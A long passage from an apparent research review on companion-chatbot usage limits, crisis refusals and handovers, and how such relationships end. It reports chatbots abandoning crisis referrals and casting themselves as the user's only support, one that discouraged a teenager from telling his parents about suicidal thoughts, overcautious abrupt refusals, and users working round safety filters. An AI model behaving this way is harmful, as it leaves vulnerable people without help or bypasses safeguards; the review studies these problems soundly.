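Character.AI has imposed the strictest limits of any large companion service. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would limit users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, lower that limit over the following weeks, and end open-ended chat for them by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). They could still use characters to make videos and stories. The company said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). About 10% of its 20 million users were minors.

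The two-hour limit was already a severe cut for some teenagers. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) cites reports of teenagers using the service for up to seven hours a day, and notes that young people could easily sign up with a false age. Character.AI introduced new age checks along with the ban, but age checks have drawbacks too. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, which analyses Reddit posts probably written by teenagers, one user describes leaving a platform that asked for a face scan, for fear of being identified or hacked.

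Many teenagers grieved when Character.AI banned users under 18. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes a 13-year-old, Olga Lopez, who said she was "losing the memories I had with these bots". Another teenager had cried for days, and a third had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the decision had not been very hard.

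Some of the Reddit users wanted a different kind of limit. One suggested restrictions for younger users and a block on sexual material, which would have left the comforting and creative uses in place. Another said an app had helped them manage their mental health, but they could no longer use it because of their age. A third had a panic attack after waking up to find a site down. Although this was an outage rather than a cap, it suggests how a sudden cut-off could affect the users who rely on a chatbot most.

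KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the state for a public warning because he or she was concerned that young people might harm themselves when they lost access. The article recalls the 14-year-old who died in 2024. He had become despondent when his mother took away his phone as a punishment, and she later saw this as partly grief. One case can't show how great the risk was for two million users, and it is also a reason to keep children away from such characters.

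Character.AI lowered the cap gradually, as doctors do with some drugs, but the reduction took less than four weeks and ended in a ban rather than moderate use. No published study appears to have followed these teenagers to see whether they felt better by the spring, went back to friends or moved to another app. Forum posts record their first reactions, and a harmful ban would be hardest to tell from a helpful one at that stage.

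Adults kept their open-ended chats but have faced other limits. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a revolt over usage limits, advertisements, stricter guardrails and a smaller choice of models. Companies often cap use to save money or sell subscriptions, and a cap that users can pay to remove doesn't protect the most attached users, who are the most likely to pay. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. Adults may therefore lose their characters too, without having had limits that prepared them for the loss.

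### Two limits for the bereaved man

Suppose the man has written to his assistant for about an hour on 18 of the past 21 nights. One possible limit is 30 minutes a night, with a warning shortly before the end. Another is six sessions over three weeks, each up to an hour, on nights he chooses. The nightly cap would have reduced his total from about 18 hours to about nine, and the six-session limit would have reduced it to at most six.

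With the nightly cap, he would probably get to sleep earlier, but he would still turn to the chatbot almost every night. If he leads up to the hospital story slowly, as people often do, he will reach the worst part just as the warning appears. He might then stop, or he might open another assistant and start the story again, which would keep him up later than he would be with no limit.

Six sessions would give him time to finish the story and calm down before he stopped. They would also leave at least 12 nights when he used to write and now couldn't. On some of those nights he might ring his daughter in the evening, knowing he would have nobody to write to at one in the morning, and on others he would lie awake. He could also use up all six sessions in the first week and have none for the next two weeks.

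The six sessions would probably do more to prevent dependence, because they would break the nightly habit. The nightly cap would help him more on any one bad night, because he could always talk to the chatbot for half an hour. If his daughter is glad to hear from him and he is willing to ring her, the gaps between sessions could do him good. If he has nobody to ring, the gaps may only make him lonelier, and the nightly cap would be safer.

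Either limit would probably work better if he chose it himself. If he wants to be asleep by one, he could set the app to stop at half past twelve, and do so in the afternoon, when he is rested. He might still override it on a terrible night, but he would be less likely to feel that the company had shut him out.

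## How should a chatbot stop a conversation or hand a person to human help?

A limit that a bereaved man has chosen himself won't surprise him, but a safety filter might. Suppose he has been telling a chatbot about the hospital for forty minutes, and its replies have been kind. He types that he can't see the point of getting up in the morning. The chatbot then replies that it can't help with this and that he should call a crisis line if he is in danger. He was worn out, not thinking of suicide, and now he feels he has said something wrong.

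### The harm an abrupt refusal may do

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that can follow when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly break off an emotional conversation. The harm is secondary because the safeguard adds it to whatever was already troubling the person.

Ni and Yang reason from psychotherapy. Therapists learn to notice and repair a breakdown of trust with a patient, which they call a rupture. Professional ethics forbid them to abandon a patient by ending treatment without warning or referral, partly because this can revive the pain of earlier rejections. Ni and Yang acknowledge that talking to a chatbot lacks the shared goals, informed consent and accountability of therapy. But they argue that someone who has confided in a chatbot may still take its refusal as a rejection, and may then be less willing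 to seek help from anyone. A therapist may also override a patient's wishes by calling an ambulance, but can explain why and stay involved.

Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis. Their main example is an anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated warning interrupted. Such posts show that a refusal can hurt, but not how often or for how long.

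In a United States study, *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user said that when ChatGPT refused to continue, "I felt like I was losing a friend". Another mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He found this infantilising because he had only been talking about getting older.

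The survey participants also rated descriptions of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). On average, they expected a refusal to be slightly harmful in the short term (3.49) and about neutral in the long term (4.07). These are opinions about cases taken mainly from online complaints, and only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which probably made the advice easier to accept.

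### The Compassionate Completion Standard

Ni and Yang propose replacing the sudden refusal with a gradual, ten-step one, which they call the Compassionate Completion Standard. It draws on how therapists repair ruptures with clients and on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that explores a person's own reasons for and against a change.

| Step | What the chatbot does | What it might write to the bereaved man |
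|---|---|---|
| Early disclosure | Explains its safety rules before any subject sets them off | "I have rules about some subjects. If one comes up, I'll tell you." |
| Soft hold | Registers the risk and slows down without stopping | "Can we stay with that last sentence for a minute?" |
| Validation | Acknowledges the feeling | "After three weeks of nights like this, anyone would be worn out." |
| Explanation | Describes the rule in plain words | "What you wrote is something I have to take seriously, so I may not be able to go on as before." |
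| Shared decision | Offers two to four safe options | "Would you like to try a calming exercise, write to your daughter or find someone to ring?" |
| Matching the feeling | Responds to strong emotion in a steady, unscripted tone | "That was a terrible night." |
| Ownership | Attributes the limit to its own design | "You did nothing wrong by telling me." |
| Handover | Helps plan the next contact, or continues an exercise | "Shall we work out what you want to say to her?" |
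| Check | Asks whether the plan suits the person | "Does that seem manageable tomorrow?" |
| Closing summary | Sums up what the person has done and how to resume | "You've written the message. We can carry on another night." |

The early disclosure is the easiest step to defend, because it takes little effort and both the users and the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted something like it. The ownership step addresses several users' complaint that refusals had shamed them. One user praised Replika for saying that it was still learning to talk about a topic, which put the fault on the software. That wording would be misleading if the company had blocked the topic on purpose, so it is better to say plainly that a rule applies.

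The order of the steps is a problem because a helpline first appears among the options in the fifth step, after several soothing replies. Current chatbots recommend help much sooner. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, each opening with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them. A company that followed the standard literally would make someone in danger wait longer for a helpline number than they do today. It could avoid this by showing the number at once and using the other steps to talk about it.

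The extra steps could also prolong a dangerous conversation, as Ni and Yang themselves warn. Models tend to handle long conversations about suicide less well than single messages. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in 86% of longer scenarios. The two tests used different material, so the gap isn't due to length alone. Still, a protocol that adds several exchanges gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

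Gentle wording can also hide the fact that a chatbot is applying a rule. One of Tang and colleagues' participants said that soft refusals, which redirect the conversation in a friendly tone, seemed kinder to newcomers. Over time she came to prefer blunt ones, because she could at least tell when a rule had been applied. The standard's explanation step should help users recognize this, provided that the chatbot doesn't obscure the explanation with sympathy.

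The closing summary creates a different problem because it invites the user back to the chatbot just after a conversation meant to lead them towards someone else. In Ni and Yang's example, the chatbot tells the user that when they come back, "we can keep building on what's working for you". This promise may reassure someone who fears they have lost their only listener, and a trauma therapist also returns to an unfinished memory at the next session. But with the man, the chatbot would do better to end by mentioning his daughter's reply than another night of chatting.

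Ni and Yang report no trial of the standard and call for randomised trials. Researchers could start with refusals in ordinary conversations, such as the one about a drink, rather than with people in crisis. They could randomly give people either the usual refusal or a staged one, with the same referral in both, and measure distress the next day and whether people had contacted anyone. If the staged version made no difference in these conversations, Ni and Yang's case for using it in a crisis would be much weaker.

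### When the model closes the chat

Most refusals leave the chat open, so the person can keep typing. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation, mainly because it was unsure whether its models might have a welfare worth protecting. In tests, Claude Opus 4 had tended to end harmful conversations when it could.

Claude may close a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructs it not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. This should prevent the ending that Ni and Yang describe, as long as Claude recognises the risk, which could be hard when someone is both desperate and abusive. If Claude closed a chat by mistake, the user could still start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

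The bereaved man could also use the feature to keep to his own limit by asking Claude to close the chat at half past twelve.

### From a phone number to a person

A handover moves someone from the chatbot to human help. It is cold if the person just gets a number or a link and has to make contact themselves, and warm if someone introduces them to the helper or arranges the contact.

Claude's app mostly offers the cold kind of handoff. A classifier, a small separate model, scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it finds them, a banner offers helplines that the user can call, text or message online. ThroughLine, which keeps a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the list. Users can also make a safety plan with a free tool from the nonprofit Koko, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. A safety plan is a short personal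 guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helpline or to Koko. This protects privacy, but the man would have to tell his story again to a stranger.

In ChatGPT, the first step may be routing, which switches the user to a different model, as happened to GPT-4o's users in September 2025. OpenAI's stated reason is that its reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). The switch is temporary and made message by message, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). ChatGPT names the model in use if asked, but a user who doesn't ask may notice only a change in tone, which could itself feel like an interruption. Routing may produce a safer reply, but it doesn't bring in a person. OpenAI has also introduced safety summaries,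 which carry information about earlier signs of danger into later conversations.

Since May 2026 adults have also been able to choose a "trusted contact", another adult whom ChatGPT may alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the procedure. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If the monitoring software later detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, that mentions self-harm in general terms and asks them to check in. This is more personal than a helpline number because someone who already knows the user is asked to reach out.

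Human staff can do more in a clinical service. In a trial published in 2025, about 100 people used Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, while staff monitored the conversations. The staff stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from the chatbot. This would be very hard to do for a general assistant. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.35 million people, so a team that checked every case each week would have to review about 8,000 an hour.

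Character.AI announced in October 2024 that phrases about suicide or self-harm would bring up a pop-up with details of the US suicide prevention lifeline. In an older test, a Character.AI chatbot and Claude did not give a crisis line number until two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts, and four of the seven chatbots tested gave no specific number at all (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, 2025). Nepal and colleagues' audit shows that general assistants now respond much faster, but it did not include companion apps. According to a review by researchers at the helpline Crisis Text Line, companions still tend to do worse than general assistants in simulated crises involving teenagers, and to make fewer referrals (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, 2026).

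### Few people call the number

No chatbot company has published figures on how many young users follow up on the referrals they are given. Zuromski and colleagues note that the companies have data on clicks, but nobody outside the companies has examined it. The researchers also found no studies of whether a warm handover from a chatbot leads more people to get help.

Evidence from other online services suggests that few people go on to human help when pointed to it. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline has an anonymous self-test on its website, which about 3,800 people complete each month. About 70% of them score high for suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* reports on a tool that encouraged people at risk to use crisis services. Nobody who answered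 the follow-up survey reported having used one. The most common reasons they gave were that they didn't think it would help (46%) and that they had handled the problem on their own (42%).

People who turn to chatbots in a crisis may be especially unlikely to call a helpline. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. A third had chosen the chatbot because they feared that people would judge them, and a helpline number would direct them back to a person.

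Referrals by people seem to work better. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, describes a US study of suicidal and other crisis callers to a telephone helpline. Of those the helpline referred to mental health care, 44% went on to use it. But these callers had already phoned for help, so they were probably more willing to accept it than someone typing to a chatbot.

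Researchers have tried to increase the use of crisis services by addressing people's reasons for not calling. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested this on Koko's app in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*. A short automated exchange that corrected misconceptions about crisis services increased their use by 23%.

The Dutch helpline then tried something similar with 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting it. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, asked all of them why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The most common answer was that their problems weren't serious enough. Half then read a message tailored to their answer, with quotations from counsellors and a person who had sought help, and the other half read standard advice.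 Everyone who reached the end could press a button that took them straight to the helpline.

Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the standard group pressed the button, not a significant difference, though the tailored group rated themselves slightly more likely to get in touch later. Both rates were far above the usual 10%, perhaps because everyone had thought about their reasons and then seen a direct link. However, the participants were volunteers, and more than a third dropped out. If none of the dropouts used the link, the overall rate falls to about 22%, but a button still costs a company almost nothing to add.

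Companies still have reasons to do no more than display a crisis line number. They can easily show a regulator or a court that a chatbot displayed one, and some laws now require a referral. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a California court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. Two researchers at Data & Society argue in Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health* that platforms should go further and "build exits", including live connections to local crisis lines and clinics. They also want companies to record when a system detected a risk, how it responded and where it failed, so that independent reviewers can check its performance. Such records would show how many people reached help, but they would also preserve some of the most private things that users write.

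### When the user says no

Many people will decline the first offer of help, and chatbots differ widely in what they do next. In an audit by Nepal and colleagues, a simulated user answered each referral with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", up to ten times. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending outside help after one refusal at least half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always did, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending it after the tenth refusal in nearly every conversation.

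Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but once the user had changed the subject, it asked whether they were safe in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Neither approach is obviously right. Only 2% of the replies that urged people to seek help asked what was stopping them, as a helper trained in suicide prevention would. The question matters because someone who fears that the police will come needs a different answer from someone who can't afford a therapist.

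Across the 17 chatbots, those that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80). After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere". Many lonely people would find this comforting, but it also implies that they needn't look for anyone else. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer one dropped the referral sooner.

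Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that rates technology for families, was more favourable about Claude. Its testers found that Claude offered a way to call or text the US crisis line 988 from within the chat, and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. Both results may be right, because Common Sense Media tested the product, several months earlier, while Nepal and colleagues tested models without the instructions and safety features that an app may add. In Claude's app, the banner can appear whatever the model writes, although it then doesn't reappear for about two hours. Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because it found that a general assistant can't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18.

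### Where handover fails

A warm handover needs a counsellor who is free at that moment, and sometimes nobody is. In 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the predecessor of 988, could respond to only about 30% of the online chats and 56% of the text messages it received, though it has expanded a great deal since then. The chatbot may also give out wrong information about emergency resources. Zuromski and colleagues cite a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered such resources but often got the details wrong.

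False alarms are unavoidable when serious risk is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 0.15% of users OpenAI estimates are at risk, and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag about 5,000, so nearly four in five alerts would be false. That may be acceptable for a banner the user can dismiss, but not for a message telling the man's daughter that her father had mentioned self-harm, so OpenAI has good reason to have people check first.

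The checking also has a drawback, because a stranger may read the conversation. Some users fear what happens after a handover more than the distress itself. One of Tang and colleagues' participants avoided 988 because a call might lead to a police visit, and because the service had once checked her location. US crisis lines can send emergency services without the caller's consent if they believe the danger is imminent. A chatbot that conceals this possibility may get more people to call, but those who are then surprised by emergency services at their door are unlikely to call again.

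The person a user would normally trust may also be part of the problem. One respondent in Ajmani and colleagues' survey had no support apart from a boyfriend, and had turned to AI because of trouble with him. The difficulty is greater for children. OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. To show why that could matter, Zuromski and colleagues describe a 16-year-old who died in 2025 after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. But they note that fear of such alerts may stop young people from seeking help, and that some parents are a danger to their child. No study has shown that a chatbot can identify those parents.

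### A handover for an ordinary bad night

The man's remark about getting up in the morning is ambiguous, so the chatbot should ask him directly whether he is thinking about killing himself. Suppose he says no and explains that the house is unbearable at breakfast, when Ruth used to read the paper aloud. In that case, he needs company more than a crisis service.

A referral can match that. *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot* describes a prototype that offered breathing exercises and self-help to people with milder distress, and reserved crisis lines and clinicians for those in greater distress. For the man, the chatbot might suggest his daughter and a local bereavement group, and a visit to his doctor if he still can't sleep. It could also mention a helpline once, so that he knows he has somewhere to ring at that hour. Many helplines take calls from people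 who are simply lonely.

It should then find out what is stopping him from talking to his daughter. He says it's nearly two in the morning and he doesn't want to worry her. To deal with the late hour, the chatbot can help him write a message to send after breakfast, perhaps "I'm not sleeping well. Could you ring me tonight?" His fear of worrying her is harder to address, because he may be right that she will worry. The chatbot could ask whether he would want to know if she were the one lying awake. If he still doesn't want to tell her, it should accept that and ask whether he would find it easier to talk to the bereavement group.

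The name and meeting time of one group, with a rough idea of what happens at a first visit, would be more useful to him than a list of ten groups. The chatbot should check that the details are current, or tell him that it can't. It could also offer to help him write to the organiser, so that somebody expects him. That would be closer to a warm handover than a cold one, and he would choose what to share.

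If he comes back the next night, the chatbot could ask once whether he sent the message. A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study suggested such follow-ups because people dislike disappointing someone they feel close to. That reluctance could get him to ring his daughter, but it could also make him feel he owes the chatbot a report. If he hasn't sent the message, asking what got in the way is more likely to help than reminding him every evening.

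If he had answered yes to the question about suicide, the order would change. The chatbot should give him a number he can ring immediately and ask whether anyone can be with him. If he refuses, it should ask why and keep trying to connect him to someone. In that case, it would be right to wake his daughter.

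## How should a long relationship with a chatbot be ended?

Suppose the man's daughter now rings most evenings, he has been to the bereavement group twice, and he writes to the chatbot about Ruth only once a week. A therapist would suggest agreeing on a last session. The app offers nothing similar, and he still needs it for letters to the pension office. So the conversation about Ruth continues until he loses interest or the company changes something.

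### No natural end and no protection from a sudden one

Knox and colleagues describe two harmful traits of AI companions that seem opposite. One is "the absence of natural endpoints", because nothing in the companion's existence ends the relationship. The other is "vulnerability to product sunsetting", the risk that a company will withdraw the product or change it beyond recognition.

A relationship with a chatbot has no natural endpoint, so the user has to end it, and some feel guilty about doing so. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who had read that deleting an account erases the companion. The user began to worry about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to her, and avoided her for a day because they could not face the question.

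Commercial incentives help explain both traits, since a company gains by keeping a paying customer indefinitely and by closing a product that loses money. Designers who work in short cycles may also never see how people use a companion after several years. People also have no shared customs for leaving a chatbot, although they have them for funerals and a colleague's last day.

Knox and colleagues offer these causal links as hypotheses and have not tested them. They also define harm broadly, counting a companion as harmful if the person would have been better off without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By this definition, a companion can harm someone whose life it has improved. They acknowledge that human relationships often end in great suffering, so it is unclear whether a companion that never leaves is worse. They mainly argue that companies could design better endings, and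 they do not show that permanent companions leave people worse off.

### The empathic shutdown problem

Knox and colleagues describe an "empathic shutdown problem", in which users who have grown fond of a companion refuse to shut it down even though they believe it is dangerous, much as families sometimes shield a relative who has committed a crime. AI safety researchers have long asked whether an AI system would let people switch it off, but in this case the companion does not have to resist, because its users are unwilling to shut it down. Even if a product is only mildly harmful, such as a moderately addictive app, many individual refusals could add up to serious harm.

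The evidence so far is indirect. In a 2018 experiment, people were more likely to leave a small robot on if it had objected to being switched off, and many said they felt compassion for it. But the robot posed no danger. The campaign for GPT-4o showed that attached users can persuade a company to bring a model back, but they valued the model and did not consider it a threat.

Any attempt to make endings gentler is complicated, because whatever helps users keep a companion they love also helps them keep one that is bad for them.

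### How users make sense of an ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues have made the most detailed study of how users react to endings. They collected 307,717 posts, excluding deleted and empty ones, from five Reddit communities about AI companions and chatbots. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 500 and agreed that 50 (10%) were about a discontinuation. They then used an OpenAI model to find similar posts in the full collection, and closely analysed about 800. They stopped when they found no new ideas in two successive rounds of about 100 posts.

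The model flagged 86,551 posts, or 28% of the collection, and the paper's introduction mentions "over 80,000 posts discussing endings". In the sample the researchers had read themselves, the share was about 10%. If that share is right for the whole collection, the true number is closer to 31,000. The main findings don't depend on this count, because the researchers discarded irrelevant posts as they read.

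Many users thought of their companion as separate from the platform that ran it. One wrote that they had started on GPT and "now he's running in Kindroid", a companion app. Some also saw the companion as separate from the language model. When a reply sounded generic, they felt that the standard chatbot had interrupted their partner.

This way of thinking affected whom they blamed. Users who blamed the platform believed the real companion was still there, "trapped behind the Safety Layer" as one put it, and looked for ways to get it back. Users who thought the companion itself had changed, or had chosen to leave them, were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over.

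Attempts at repair could last a long time. People copied old conversations into new services, rewrote instructions and looked for ways round safety filters. One user, who kept reloading an archive of letters and memories and expected the companion to fail again each time, wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to recover more easily, even when it hurt. One person made rules against going back, sending "one last message" or looking for a replacement character, and found other people to talk to. Another, who had realised with a companion's help that they were transgender, left because they wanted to live openly offline.

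These findings don't show that believing a companion can be repaired causes people to get stuck. Anyone who asks a forum how to fix a companion must think it can be fixed, so the belief and the repair attempts were bound to appear together. People who leave by choice may already have been ready to go, and those who recover quickly have little reason to keep posting. The paper is also inconsistent, since its summary table lists repeated repair as a common response to every kind of ending, but the text reports it mainly among people who thought the loss was reversible.

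Users are sometimes right to hope for a reversal, since Replika and OpenAI both restored what they had removed. A company can at least tell users whether a change is permanent, and it should call a change permanent only if it does not intend to reverse it.

### Four principles based on theories of grief

Poonsiriwong and colleagues turn to psychology for ways to help people who get stuck. The family therapist Pauline Boss developed the idea of ambiguous loss in the 1970s, while working with the families of soldiers missing in action. Such families find it hard to mourn because they can neither confirm the death nor rule it out. Boss later applied the idea to dementia, in which the person is still there but seems to have gone. A companion chatbot that still answers but seems like someone else is a similar case.

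The dual process model, which Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut published in 1999, holds that bereaved people cope by moving back and forth between grieving and rebuilding their lives. The man might spend one evening with photographs of Ruth and the next working out how to cook for one. Someone who keeps trying to repair a companion chatbot is stuck in grieving.

In Robert Neimeyer's theory of meaning reconstruction, people mourn by revising their life story so that the loss has a place in it. A user might, for example, come to see a companion chatbot as something that got them through a terrible year.

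The researchers combine these theories with self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others. They derive four design principles and illustrate each with mock-up screens.

| Principle | Main theory behind it | What the mock-up does |
|---|---|---|
| Closure, not ambiguous loss | Ambiguous loss | Invites the user to end the relationship, makes clear that the ending is final and marks it with a shared ritual |
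| Restoration, not rumination | Dual process model and meaning reconstruction | Invites the user to "explore a new story", then reviews the social skills they have built up |
| Practice, not artificial intimacy | Research on why people see machines as human, and on learning with gradually reduced help | Labels role-play clearly, keeps an exit button visible and asks how the user could apply the practice with people |
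| Relatedness, not dependency | Self-determination theory | Suggests getting back in touch with a friend and helps write the message |

In the mock-ups, the companion is a cloud because people know that clouds form and disperse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues have not tested any of these designs with users.

Boss would probably object to the emphasis on closure. In *The Myth of Closure* (2021), she argues that people with an ambiguous loss do better by learning to live with uncertainty than by trying to end it. But the family of a missing soldier often has nobody to ask. A company usually knows whether it plans to bring a model back, so it can remove much of the uncertainty by telling people.

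One of the screens seems likely to backfire. It invites users to end the relationship after they have overcome their anxiety and contacted a friend, so they might learn that making friends means losing their companion. The designs also best suit someone shy who wants to practise talking to people. The bereaved man already knows how to do that. He misses Ruth, so a screen praising his social skills would seem absurd to him. The researchers acknowledge that some users have no accepting community to move on to, and that the theories come from Western psychology and may not suit everyone.

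### Planning for the end from the start

In *Beyond Feeling Better*, Wang, Young and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should plan for the ending long before it comes. They propose "capability-sustaining emotional dialogue", which is support that relieves distress while preserving people's ability to manage emotions, cope with problems, make decisions and stay connected to others. One of its six commitments, "transition and termination safety", requires developers to treat a model change, a handover or a shutdown as part of the support they provide.

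Researchers have mostly ignored how these relationships end. Wang and colleagues checked the titles and abstracts of 91 papers on emotional support chatbots and related systems, 60 of which built or evaluated a system. Of those 60, 57 aimed mainly at relief, and only one considered any of a group of risks that included dependency, loss of autonomy and termination. None of the 91 followed users over time. Wang and colleagues did not check the full texts, some of which may discuss endings.

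They also suggest how a developer could score an ending. In simplified form:

score = −(*a* × separation distress + *b* × repair attempts − *c* × successful transfer to other support)

The developer chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Distress and repeated repair attempts lower the score, and finding other support raises it. Choosing the weights involves a moral judgement. If a shutdown makes a hundred people miserable for a week and leads ten of them to join a support group, it could look like a success or a failure depending on the weights.

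A second measure could help someone decide whether they are ready to stop. It is the number of times they use the chatbot to manage a feeling, divided by the number of times they manage one by any means. If the man has ten bad nights in a month, writes to the chatbot on seven, talks to his daughter on two and copes alone on one, his figure is 0.7. If it has fallen to 0.2 by the autumn, he would probably lose little by stopping, provided the alternatives help him.

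No one has yet built and tested a chatbot that follows the research programme Wang and colleagues set out, so companies that plan to close or change a companion have to choose among simpler measures.

### Notice and a farewell period

Companies often offer little help when a relationship ends. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company closed, restricted or altered a companion. Users had adequate notice in ten of them. The company provided practical help, such as chat exports, refunds or access to an older version, in only eight. The researchers looked mainly for changes that had upset users, so they may have missed some that went smoothly.

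Advance notice gives people time to save their records and say what they want to say. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Wang and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that distress falls as notice gets longer. But Do and colleagues' description suggests that the experiment only compared a warning with a sudden ending. If so, it doesn't show whether 30 days' notice is better than ten.

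Do and colleagues also analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments from before and after 19 of the events. They found no immediate difference in distress between events with and without adequate notice, though depressive language rose slightly faster afterwards when notice was inadequate. Practical help seemed to matter more. When a company offered none, the odds that a post showed signs of loneliness rose by 49% more than when it offered some. The difference then shrank by almost 4% a day, so it would have disappeared after about ten days.

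These estimates are very uncertain. The true value of the 49% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 108%, and the study can't show which kind of help made the difference. It also used a single start date for each event, so it couldn't separate distress at an announcement from distress at the change itself.

The case against advance notice is that it can prolong dread and that some changes can't wait. If a companion is encouraging users to harm themselves, the company should not keep it running for another month so that people can say goodbye.

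During a farewell period, the company keeps the companion running so that users can have some last conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest "sunset modes", in which the companion mentions the coming change. Some people would value this, including the GPT-4o user who wished they could have said goodbye. But a farewell period may also deepen the bond. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting grew most in the final week. A character that talks about its own approaching death also invites the user to comfort it, as manipulative farewells do. And a company could easily sell a few extra days to desperate users.

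A farewell would carry less risk if the company announced the date in its own name and the companion expressed no fear of the ending. Knox and colleagues recommend that companions avoid expressing fear or suffering by default. The farewell should also be optional, since some users would rather stop without one.

### Exporting chats and moving the companion

Many users already try to preserve their companions themselves. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of the discussions about model updates and loss involved ways of doing this, such as keeping diaries or saving chats as PDFs.

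Letting users export their chats is probably the easiest measure to justify. The man's chats contain three weeks of writing about Ruth, and he may want to keep it even if he never opens the app again. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that such records help people make sense of a loss. But an archive can also encourage endless attempts at repair, and it leaves very private material on a laptop that other people may use.

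An export option must also be easy to find. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on the social network RedNote about China's 2026 shutdowns. One user reported that Doubao had no export option, although ByteDance had announced one. Others asked for read-only access, which would let them reread old conversations but not continue them. That could preserve the record without suggesting that the companion might answer again.

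Moving a companion to another service is more ambitious. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports interviews with people who had moved their partners from ChatGPT to rivals such as Claude, Grok and Gemini, usually by copying memory logs and custom instructions. Some doubted that the partner's identity would survive the move.

Yuan and colleagues found that transferring a companion had mixed results. One user could talk naturally with the transferred companion, which still had details from their earlier conversations. Another companion referred to events that had never happened. A third user said the change in their companion's manner after the transfer was like losing a lover for the second time. Transferring a companion doesn't help people who see it as inseparable from its model, as many of the GPT-4o users in Lai's study did.

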